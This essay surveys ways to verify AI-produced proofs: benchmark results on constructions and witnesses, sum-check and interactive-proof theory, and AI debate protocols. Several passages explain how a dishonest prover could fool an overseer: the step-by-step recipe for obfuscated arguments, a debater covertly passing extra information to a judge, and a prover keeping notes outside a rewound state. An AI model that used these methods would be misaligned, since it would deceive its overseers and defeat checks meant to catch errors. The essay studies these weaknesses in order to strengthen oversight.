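Balunović and colleagues also varied the numbers in their problems, producing 475 versions. The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 54% but solved every version of only 35% of the problems. Those scores are out of date, but the method would suit a verifier well. A prover that claims a construction for every n should be able to produce the object for an n that the verifier picks. The verifier has to pick n carefully, though. One of the problems asks for an n × n matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers elsewhere, and rank at most 3. Every 2 × 2 matrix meets the rank condition, so success at n = 2 is no evidence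 that the construction works for larger n.

*ComBench*, from June 2026, has 100 problems, half of which require both a proof and a construction, so the quality of one can be compared with the validity of the other. A Gemini model grades the written proof as 0, 1, 6 or 7 out of 7, using guidelines for each problem, and a Python program tests the construction. If the construction fails, a 7 becomes a 6 and a 6 becomes a 1. On these 50 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 72.3% for its proofs, and 75.0% of its constructions passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had the same pass rate, with proof averages of 68.9% and 66.3%.

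These averages don't directly give the share of solutions in which a good proof came with a bad object, but the scoring rule allows an estimate. Failed constructions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 72.3% to 68.4%. If every reduction was the large one, from 6 to 1, about 5% of its solutions combined a high proof grade with a failed object. If many reductions were the small one, from 7 to 6, the share was larger, but it can't exceed 25%, because no more than 25% of the objects failed. Grader errors may add a little noise. People who reviewed 50 of the grader's grades agreed with 45, called four borderline and rejected one.

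One of these cases again concerns uphill paths. GPT-5.5 correctly proved that every n × n board has at least 2n(n − 1) + 1 of them. To show that some board has exactly that many, it had to choose cells to delete so that the rest formed a tree, a connected network without loops. It wrote that "the standard zig-zag deletion pattern" would do this, but never said which cells the pattern deletes. The grader gave the proof 6 out of 7, but the board was not valid. None of the ten models, with four attempts each, produced both a complete proof and a valid board. A request for a construction is best at exposing this kind of gap, where a familiar-sounding name takes the place of the hard step.

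A model can also give a correct construction but a flawed proof. Kimi K2.6 worked on a puzzle in which the player adds stones to a board in groups of three, clears full rows and columns, and tries to end with an empty board. This is possible exactly when the side of the board is a multiple of 3. Kimi's sequence of moves passed the program's check. But in its proof that no other size works, Kimi reached an equation, wrote that it gave no contradiction yet, and then asserted the result anyway. The proof scored 1 out of 7.

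### What a witness cannot prove

A valid witness can even support a wrong answer. Another *ComBench* problem asks for 100 different pairs of non-negative whole numbers. Two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) match if ad − bc is 1 or −1, and the task is to find the largest possible number of matches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 99 and gave the pairs (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), ..., (1, 99), in which each pair matches the next. A verifier that recounted the matches would also get 99, although more matches are possible with other pairs.

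The right answer is 197. Replacing (1, 99) with (0, 1) gives a pair that matches all of the other 99. Those 99 pairs still have 98 matches among themselves, and 98 + 99 = 197. DeepSeek's list proved that the maximum is at least 99, and the new list proves that it is at least 197. No list can prove that a better one doesn't exist. That takes an argument about all possible lists, which a verifier has to question step by step like any other proof. Balunović and colleagues adapted 31 problems that originally asked for a maximum or minimum, and their programs test only what a witness can prove, which is that a value can be reached.

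The same limit applies to every general statement, including the upper bound in the earlier triangle-free graph example. Testing can settle such a statement only when there are finitely many cases and a program can check them all.

A program also checks only the conditions written into it. If they are weaker than those of the original problem, it will accept some objects that don't solve that problem. If it requires one particular format, it may reject a correct object because of a misplaced bracket. When Balunović and colleagues let o3-mini correct its output after messages about formatting, its accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. After a failed run, the verifier should therefore ask the reasoner again before rejecting the claim.

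### Existence without an example

Some valid proofs show that an object exists without producing it. A famous case concerns Ramsey numbers, which are defined using N points with a line between every two, each line coloured red or blue. The Ramsey number R(k, k) is the smallest N for which every colouring contains k points with all the lines between them in one colour.

For k = 3, a witness is enough to prove a lower bound on R(k, k). The textbook chapter *Probability makes counting (sometimes) easy* draws a pentagon with its sides in one colour and its diagonals in the other. No three of the five points are joined by three lines of the same colour, so R(3, 3) is greater than 5.

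In 1947 Paul Erdős proved that R(k, k) is greater than 2 to the power k/2 for every k from 3 upwards, without colouring a single line. His method is to count the bad colourings and show that there are too few of them to use up all the colourings. Here is the count for k = 4 and six points:

1. Six points have 15 lines between them, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 colourings.
2. Any four of the points have 6 lines between them. For these lines to share a colour, they must be all red or all blue, which leaves the other 9 lines free. That gives 2 × 2⁹ = 1,024 bad colourings for each group of four.
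3. There are 15 ways to choose four points out of six, so at most 15 × 1,024 = 15,360 colourings are bad. Some may count twice, which only makes the true number smaller.
4. At least 32,768 − 15,360 = 17,408 colourings are therefore good, and R(4, 4) is greater than 6.

The argument proves that more than half of all colourings are good but doesn't identify any of them. Erdős (1957) wrote that he obtained the bound by an existence proof, "not by actually constructing a graph". With six points, a verifier could still insist on an example, and the prover would find one quickly by splitting the points into two groups of three and colouring the lines within the groups red and those between them blue.

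With larger numbers the demand becomes pointless. For k = 20, Erdős's theorem covers 1,024 points. The same counting argument shows that if the prover tossed a coin to colour each line, the colouring would be bad less than once in a thousand trillion attempts. So the prover can easily produce a colouring that is almost certainly a witness. But to confirm this directly, a program would have to check more than 10⁴¹ groups of 20 points. The counting argument is therefore the only practical reason to believe in the colouring, and it already proved the claim without one.

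A verifier that refuses any existence claim without an example would falsely reject this proof. In a milder case from *ComBench*, GPT-5.5 proved that if dominoes can cover a board of a certain kind, exactly one covering avoids two forbidden patterns. The grader gave the proof full marks, but the model's covering for the specific board in the question failed the program's check. The benchmark's rule deducts one point out of seven for this, which seems about right because the general proof does not depend on that covering.

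A better rule is to require either an example or an argument that one must exist, and to question the argument like any other. The natural challenge to Erdős's proof is to ask for the total number of colourings and the bound on the number of bad ones. For seven points and k = 4, there are 2,097,152 colourings, and the bound is 35 × 65,536 = 2,293,760. The bound exceeds the total, so the count doesn't prove that a good colouring exists, although some do. A prover that used this method for seven points would reach a true conclusion by an invalid proof, which the verifier could detect by comparing the two numbers.

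### Objections need witnesses too

The same standard applies to the verifier. In Hintikka's game, "not" makes the players swap roles, so a verifier that calls a general statement false is claiming that a counterexample exists and has to name one. The prover can check an objection like "step 4 fails for n = 7", but not one like "step 4 looks doubtful".

The verifier can also support an objection with other kinds of evidence. It may identify a false line and show the calculation, or name a theorem that the prover has misapplied and say which condition fails. Suppose a prover argues that 1/x must equal zero somewhere between −1 and 1 because it is negative at one end and positive at the other. The theorem behind this reasoning requires a function without breaks, and the verifier can point out that 1/x is undefined at x = 0.

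A counterexample can refute an argument without refuting its conclusion. In the problem of the 100 pairs, DeepSeek argued that connecting all matching pairs with lines gives a tree, so 100 pairs have at most 99 matches. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all match one another and form a loop, which a tree can't contain. This refutes the argument, but 99 could still be the right answer, so a verifier that has only this counterexample should ask for a new proof. The list with 197 matches refutes the answer itself, so a verifier that has it can reject the claim.

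The verifier should be able to object to a gap in a proof without giving a counterexample. A proof that jumps from the axioms straight to Fermat's Last Theorem has a gap, but the jump has no counterexample because the theorem is true. A verifier that needed a counterexample for every objection would let through any gap in the proof of a true theorem. An objection without a counterexample should therefore count as a challenge that the prover must answer by filling in the step. The step-level system described earlier follows this rule when it marks a step as open instead of flawed.

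## What complexity theory proves about questioning a prover

Hintikka's game sets no limit on how long the players may think, or on how hard the last statement is to check. Complexity theory adds such limits and studies which claims a verifier with modest computing power can settle by questioning a prover with far more, and how often the verifier will be wrong. The theorems are exact, but they depend on assumptions about the claim, the prover and the questions that don't all hold when a language model defends a proof in English.

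### Debate and the ladder of quantifiers

"Modest computing power" has a standard meaning here. The judge or verifier must finish in polynomial time, so its work may grow like n² or n³ with the length n of the question, but not like 2ⁿ. To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge of their 2018 debate with any procedure H of this kind, which reads the question q and the players' moves and returns yes or no. With more moves, the same judge can settle harder problems:

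| Moves | What the judge can settle | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| Alice names x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice names x, Bob names y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | n alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with q | as many alternations as moves | PSPACE |

P contains the problems the judge can solve alone, and NP contains those where it can check a witness. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE is short. By a textbook theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers in front of a polynomial-time check. Alice and Bob then play Hintikka's game on this formula, with Alice defending it.

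Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting the primes below 2ⁿ. The judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but not 2ⁿ of them. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
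2. Alice claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second range.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15, the judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Until the end, the judge only checks that Alice's two numbers add up to the total she is defending, so she has to include the extra prime in one of the halves. If she had claimed six, the correct total, Bob would have had no false half to point to. For numbers of 100 binary digits, the debate takes 100 rounds, while the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a thousand trillion.

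Bob is essential because he knows which half contains the lie. A verifier without Bob could choose halves by tossing a coin, but it would follow the lie all the way down only once in 16 attempts. With 100 binary digits, it would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", since no real model plays perfectly or can solve all of PSPACE. The coin-tossing verifier's problem is instead that it asks the wrong kind of random question.

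### One prover and a few random numbers

Adi Shamir proved in a paper published in 1992 that a single prover is enough if the verifier asks better questions. The theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of claims that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by exchanging messages with one prover, with only a small chance of error, even if the prover lies and has unlimited computing power. Besides the prover's answers, the verifier needs only random numbers that the prover can't predict. Interaction matters here because computer scientists do not believe that every long computation has a much shorter written proof, as the MIT lecture notes *sumcheck* explain.

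The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which tests a claim about the sum of a formula over all inputs made of zeros and ones. Many logical questions can be written as such sums. The statement "x or y", for example, becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Its sum over the four possible inputs is 3, the number of ways to make the statement true. With 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, so the verifier can't calculate it directly.

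Take the formula g(x, y) = x + 2xy, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 3, so the sum is 4. In the order that Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, sets out for any number of variables, an honest exchange runs as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 4.
2. The prover adds up over y but leaves x open, and sends the result as a formula in X. Since g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 3X, the message is 4X.
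3. The verifier checks that this formula gives the claimed sum over X = 0 and X = 1. It does, because 0 + 4 = 4.
4. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 3, and sends it. The prover must now defend the value of 4X at X = 3, which is 12.
5. The prover puts 3 in place of x and sends g(3, Y) = 3 + 6Y.
6. The verifier checks that this gives 12 over Y = 0 and Y = 1. It does, because 3 + 9 = 12.
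7. The verifier draws a second random number, say 5. The prover's formula gives 3 + 30 = 33. The verifier calculates g(3, 5) = 3 + 2 × 15 = 33 for itself and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send 4X, because that would fail the check in step 3. It must send a different straight-line formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 5X. But two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and 5X meets 4X only at X = 0. If the verifier draws 3, the prover must defend 15, when the true value is 12. To pass step 6, it could send 3 + 9Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 12, which add up to 15. This line meets the true one, 3 + 6Y, only at Y = 0. If the verifier draws 5, it catches the prover, because the false line gives 48 and the verifier's own calculation gives 33.

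The prover escapes detection only if one of the random numbers falls where its false line meets the true one. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each of the two rounds, so the prover fails with probability at least 99/101, or about 98%. Choosing other false lines would not help, because the verifier draws each number only after the prover has sent its line. Katz shows that, in general, the chance of error is at most the sum of the formula's degrees in its variables divided by the size of the number system, which here is 2/101. With a prime of about two billion in place of 101, the bound would be about one in a billion.

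The coin-tossing verifier failed because a false claim about the primes can be wrong in just one small place. In sum-check, a false total forces the prover to send a formula that is wrong at almost every point, so the verifier can catch the error by checking almost any of them. This is also why the verifier draws numbers like 3 and 5 for x and y, which originally stood for true and false. Shamir's proof extends the method from sums to all of PSPACE by translating "for all" and "there is" into arithmetic too, with extra steps that keep the formulas' degrees low.

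### When a step is a human judgement

The verifier has to calculate g(3, 5) itself. Suppose the formula also contained a term h(x, y) for a person's answer to a yes-or-no question, with the questions labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The person could answer any of these four, but no question is labelled (3, 5). Complexity theorists represent such a person as an *oracle*, a function that both sides can consult but whose workings neither can use. A laboratory test or a web search can also be treated as an oracle. A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true whichever oracle the parties consult.

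IP = PSPACE does not relativize, which is why researchers thought a second prover was necessary. The debate theorem does relativize, because its judge applies H only to moves the players make. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers relativization necessary for an interactive proof to be useful for AI safety.

The condition matters less for formal mathematical proofs. Checking a Lean proof is an ordinary computation that involves no human judgement, so the theory of single provers applies in full, although a program can usually check such a proof with little compute anyway. Deciding whether one line of an English proof follows from the line before requires judgement. If a language model makes that judgement, someone could in principle translate the model into arithmetic and prove that it would answer yes,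 but that answer could still be wrong.

### A rival who points to the mistake

The 2018 theorem allowed both debaters unlimited computation, so an honest debater might need an impossible amount of work to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this problem for tasks that a person could check by reading a long written record of every step. In its protocols, the honest debater does little more work than the task takes, yet wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is.

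One version repeatedly halves the computation, much like the prime-counting debate does with the range. Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through, Bob disputes the first or second half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left. A simpler version uses cross-examination, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater that don't know what the other copies were asked. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. When Alice also has to find the solution, she includes it with a justification, and the same protocol covers both. A long proof fits this description if careful people could check each of its lines.

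People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each human answer as partly random. In their example, a model reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

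This version requires the final result to be stable. If no human probability moves by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must not move by more than K points, for some modest number K. The number of human judgements grows with K², and with the constants in the printed protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem therefore describes how the work grows with the length of the task, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of the amount needed.

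A proof is also a bad case for this condition. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the reader accepts it only if every step gets a yes. If the chance of a yes on each step falls from 100% to 99%, the chance of accepting the whole proof falls to about 37%. K is then close to the number of steps, and the protocol saves nothing. Taking a majority of several opinions on every step would make the result much more stable, but it would lengthen the debaters' task and help only when errors are scattered. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human answers are wrong on some questions. They also mention obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that an honest debater could not find in a reasonable time.

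*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read in bits, single zeros and ones. It describes the computation as a circuit, a network of small gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. In a circuit with a million gates, Bob's number takes 20 bits and Alice's three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits.

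Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide every problem in PSPACE, and a slightly larger class in which the judge may also use a fixed table of advice for each input length. They also prove a matching lower bound. When the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, and making random choices can reduce that number by at most three. They give "around 20" as the practical figure for inputs of that size, and their formula gives only 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. However, Bob uses most of those bits to direct the judge to the error, and the result assumes that he has unlimited computing power to find it. The bit count also leaves out the many definitions a person may need to read before checking one step of a real proof.

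Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge learns. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debater who can win with several arguments and chooses among them to serve another aim. In a debate on whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, the debater might pick true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. For the caffeine-style protocol, they prove that a debater can pass on a substantial amount of such information over many rounds while its chance of winning hardly changes. They also describe a check across several rounds that limits the specific method they study but requires more work from the judge. This problem is separate from false acceptance, since every verdict in their example may be right.

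### What one prover needs instead of a rival

Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions will hold in practice, above all the assumption that one of the two models will argue for the truth. They therefore asked whether a single prover could convince a verifier even when the task involves an oracle.

No protocol for questioning a single prover can save the verifier work on every computation with an oracle, according to a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that Chen and colleagues cite. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is valid only if a lawyer, who plays the oracle, would approve each one. The prover claims the contract is valid, but one clause is bad. A verifier that takes ten random clauses to the lawyer finds the bad one 1% of the time, and it needs to take 950 for a 95% chance. Clever questions to the prover don't help, because the lawyer's opinion on one clause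 reveals nothing about the others. If an honest rival named the bad clause, the verifier would need to consult the lawyer only once.

Chen and colleagues found two special cases that the theorem does not rule out. The first is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If the result can survive errors in up to 5% of the answers, a prover with a wrong result must have changed more than 5% of them. Sixty random checks would all miss the changed answers less than 5% of the time. The full list of questions and answers must be fixed before the verifier chooses what to check, so in their protocol the prover first sends short checksums of the list. The prover then shows, by methods related to sum-check, that its conclusion follows from the list, and the verifier puts a few of the listed questions to the oracle. When later questions depend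 on earlier answers, the protocol repeats this for each layer of questions.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right is unreliable. This is convincing for a survey of expert opinion, but a mathematical proof is usually not robust, since one false lemma can ruin it. For formal proofs, theorists can get around this with the PCP theorem, a result from the 1990s. It shows how to rewrite a proof so that any error spreads through the whole text, which gives a verifier that reads only three randomly chosen bits a real chance of detecting it. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem, like IP = PSPACE, fails once the proof depends on an oracle.

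The second special case is an oracle that behaves like a low-degree polynomial, so it has an answer even at points like (3, 5). The verifier then needs to consult it only once. Theorists have a standard way to extend any database to such a polynomial, so the result could cover claims about a fixed collection of documents. However, nobody knows how to consult such an extension of human judgement.

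*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient protocol for the robust case by having the verifier rewind the prover, which is possible with an AI model but not with a person. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover answers each question without memory of the others, so it can't adjust its lies to fit earlier questions. The verifier can therefore leave a long list of answers in the prover's memory and ask for single entries, without checksums or cryptography. The number of questions to the oracle depends only on how robust the computation is, and the prover's work stays roughly proportional to the size of the task.

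Tests of the protocol used a judge modelled on the six-pixel network from the 2018 MNIST experiment. The largest computation called this network about 67 million times. Across all sizes, the verifier called it a median of about 76 times, with a chance of error of about one in a trillion. The protocol saved running time only once the computation made about seven million calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time of a direct calculation. The small number of calls also depends on the computation tolerating many wrong answers from the judge. Seventy-six independent random checks could reach that chance of error only if about 30% of the answers had to be wrong to make the result wrong.

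The guarantee no longer holds if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. This is easy to prevent for a model that only produces text, but probably much harder for an agent that can write files or send messages. Rewinding also doesn't help with a proof that has a single bad step, because it still relies on robustness.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, drop robustness and instead require trust in the oracle's operator. The operator adds an unforgeable digital signature to each answer. The prover then collects the signed answers and gives the verifier a short cryptographic proof that they support the claim. A laboratory could sign its measurements, and a specialist could sign an opinion on each lemma. This saves the verifier time, but the specialist still has to answer every question in the task. In mathematics, where specialists'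 time is the scarce resource, that loses most of the benefit.

Their main purpose was privacy. They wanted a verifier to be able to confirm, for example, that a secret molecule passes certain tests, without the verifier learning the molecule's structure. They proved that, without signatures, no protocol can do this for all such claims, even if the verifier has as much time as the full computation takes, because the verifier has to know what the molecule is to ask the laboratory about it. This limit also applies to debate. If the laboratory signs its answers, the verifier doesn't need to ask it about the molecule.

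### Multiplying the chances of a miss

A person who questions a language model usually has no competing prover to point out errors and no polynomial to test. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on human reviewers, therefore assume that a false claim passes any one check with probability at most q. It then passes T checks with probability at most q^T. With q = 0.5, at most about 3% of false claims pass five checks.

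For some checks, the value of q has been proven. Suppose a model claims that the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, is a third matrix C. In Freivalds' check, the reviewer picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with Cr. If C is wrong, the two columns differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2 whatever arguments the model produces. As in sum-check, one wrong entry affects many of the possible random tests.

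Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication by a reviewer using the same total effort. The full multiplication would be conclusive if done perfectly, but they assume that the reviewer gets it right only 94% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a false product. In their model, each small check succeeds about 99% of the time, and five together accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. This result depends on how difficult they assume each task is. If the full multiplication were half as difficult, it too would meet their 5% limit on false acceptance.

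They also allow the reviewer to follow suspicions, provided that some questions remain random. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and the reviewer always recognises the wrong step when looking at it. If half of the questions are about randomly chosen steps, q is only guaranteed to be at most 0.995. Bringing the bound below 5% would then take about 600 rounds, whereas reading the whole proof takes 100. Questions based on suspicion may find the error much sooner, but nobody can prove a value of q for them.

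An earlier version of this work, from 2025, assumed that the rounds were independent, so that passing one check did not affect the chance of passing the next. The 2026 theorem drops this assumption and instead requires q to hold for every false claim after every possible exchange. A random draw from a complete list of requirements meets this condition, but a verifier that reads English and looks for weak steps may not, because it may never recognise some kinds of error.

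Suppose a verifier can never catch one fifth of false claims and has a 50% chance of catching each of the others in every round. After five rounds, all of the first group and about 3% of the second have passed, so 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03125 = 22.5% of false claims survive. In the first round 60% of false claims pass, so someone who used only that average would expect 0.6 to the fifth power, or 7.8%, to survive all five. Eight out of nine false claims that survive five rounds are ones the verifier can never catch, and 94% of the survivors would also pass a sixth round.

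More rounds with the same verifier can't bring the share of undetected errors below 20%, and ten rounds leave 20.1%. If a second verifier with an unrelated blind spot of the same size asked the last five questions, about 5.1% would remain. If both verifiers were blind to the same errors, 20.1% would still remain.

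## Long arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A verifier can miss even an obvious error if it never checks the step that contains it. In a debate, the opponent's job is to point to that step. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested how well opponents do this, with people in all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the error.

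### Debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* on the first trials, from the second half of 2019. Human experts stood in for future AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge without their expertise had to decide who was right. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little calculation. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They aimed for this rather than a small average improvement because they wanted to see honesty win systematically, as it does in the theory.

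Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could avoid answering directly. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and added a new question, which shifted the discussion. The researchers therefore introduced a structure in which each side listed two to four short claims and the other side could object to any of them. Each later round focused on one disputed objection from the round before, until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to decide. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

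This format exposed a different problem, because short claims are often ambiguous and a debater could decide later what a claim had meant. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but its displacement does not increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

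The fix was cross-examination, which the later work on doubly-efficient debate also uses. The opponent asks a copy of the debater what a statement meant. The system saves the copy when the debater makes the statement, so the copy doesn't know which step the opponent has attacked since. If the copy answers "only the ice", the opponent attacks the inference that the water spills. If it answers "the ice and the air", the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. A verifier could similarly ask a fresh copy of the prover what a definition means before choosing which step to challenge.

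*Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, described several further repairs. When chance decided which debater would choose the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. Under the new rules, a debater gave up a small part of their score to choose the topic. The old scoring also favoured exaggerated probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the exaggerated figure looks better than the honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore stopped counting wins and used a scoring rule that penalises misplaced confidence heavily enough to make the honest figure the best choice on average.

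One problem remained after all these changes. Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water further than the other. Barnes was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, even knowing everything both sides were thinking.

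These trials show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the researchers did most of the testing themselves and were looking for ways to break their own rules.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano called arguments like this one obfuscated. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, and the argument has only a few bad steps among a great many good ones. Neither debater knows which steps are bad, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

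They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a fast test shows that the number is not prime. This test doesn't find the factors, so the debater also offers a proof that it is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never errs. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

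1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false. But a debater who could reliably locate the false part as the ranges narrowed could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, by insisting that one of its two steps is wrong without knowing which. A judge who examines single steps will find that every step of the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

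Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that checking the proof of the test is much easier, so failing to find an error in the proof is good evidence that the proof is correct, even though failing to find a factor in some range means very little. They include the example because it is simple. They found the dishonest arguments in their physics debates harder to tell apart from honest ones.

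They also describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer once the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and implies the answer, then repeats the procedure. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that the answer is easy to defend.

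A version in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to locate. Let F be the false claim, and let A be any statement that has a 50% chance of being true as far as the debaters know. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, and the debaters don't know which. The dishonest debater can split both assertions again in the same way, using new uncertain statements, giving four assertions of which exactly one is false. After eight rounds of splitting there are 256, each with a 1 in 256 chance of being the false one. Building the argument takes very little knowledge, because it depends on statements whose truth the debaters don't know.

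A judge can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments can have the same form. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics in steps that a layperson could check. Each argument had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater. An expert may reach the same conclusion quickly by a shortcut they trust from experience, but they can't pass that experience on to the judge.

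### Ten questions about a 200-step proof

Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident in 2019 that debate would work for formal mathematics. Proofs in English are more likely to contain a flaw that neither side can find, and Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

Random checks rarely find a single error in a long proof, as with the contract with one bad clause. If one step of a 200-step proof is wrong and a verifier asks about ten steps at random, it has a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. Otherwise, it gets ten satisfactory answers and accepts the proof. Those answers are weak evidence that the proof is correct. A verifier that initially saw a 50% chance of such an error should lower its estimate only to 49%.

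If twenty of the 200 steps were wrong, ten questions would hit at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. Random questioning therefore works fairly well on careless proofs, but it is nearly useless on a proof with only one wrong step.

Questioning the weakest-looking step works much better when the prover has skipped a hard part than when the argument is obfuscated, because the bad step in an obfuscated argument looks no weaker than the others. If training rewards a prover for getting proofs accepted, it might learn to write this way without anyone intending it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) consider obfuscation a likely outcome of training in some settings, because it arose naturally in the human trials.

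A verifier that gives the verdict itself can reject a proof without finding the bad step if it has separate evidence that the conclusion is false. For example, a fast primality test shows that RSA-2048 is composite, which refutes the claim that every range of possible divisors is empty. A counterexample likewise refutes a general theorem. But when the claim is a new theorem that has survived every test anyone has tried, the proof may be the only evidence.

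### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to the problem by changing who has to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, the prover's opponent no longer has to point to a bad step and only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the procedure in plain terms:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few sub-claims.
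2. The estimator gives a probability that each sub-claim is true. These estimates can depend on one another, so the estimator can say, for example, that exactly one of ten sub-claims is false.
3. The prover names a sub-claim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits this sub-claim further, and the estimator assigns probabilities to the new parts.
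5. The judge checks whether the new probabilities are consistent with the old one. If the old estimate was off in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If it was off in the other direction, the prover loses points.
6. The players repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge directly.

The game is zero-sum and the stakes grow each round, so an honest prover that catches the estimator late in the debate can recover all its earlier losses.

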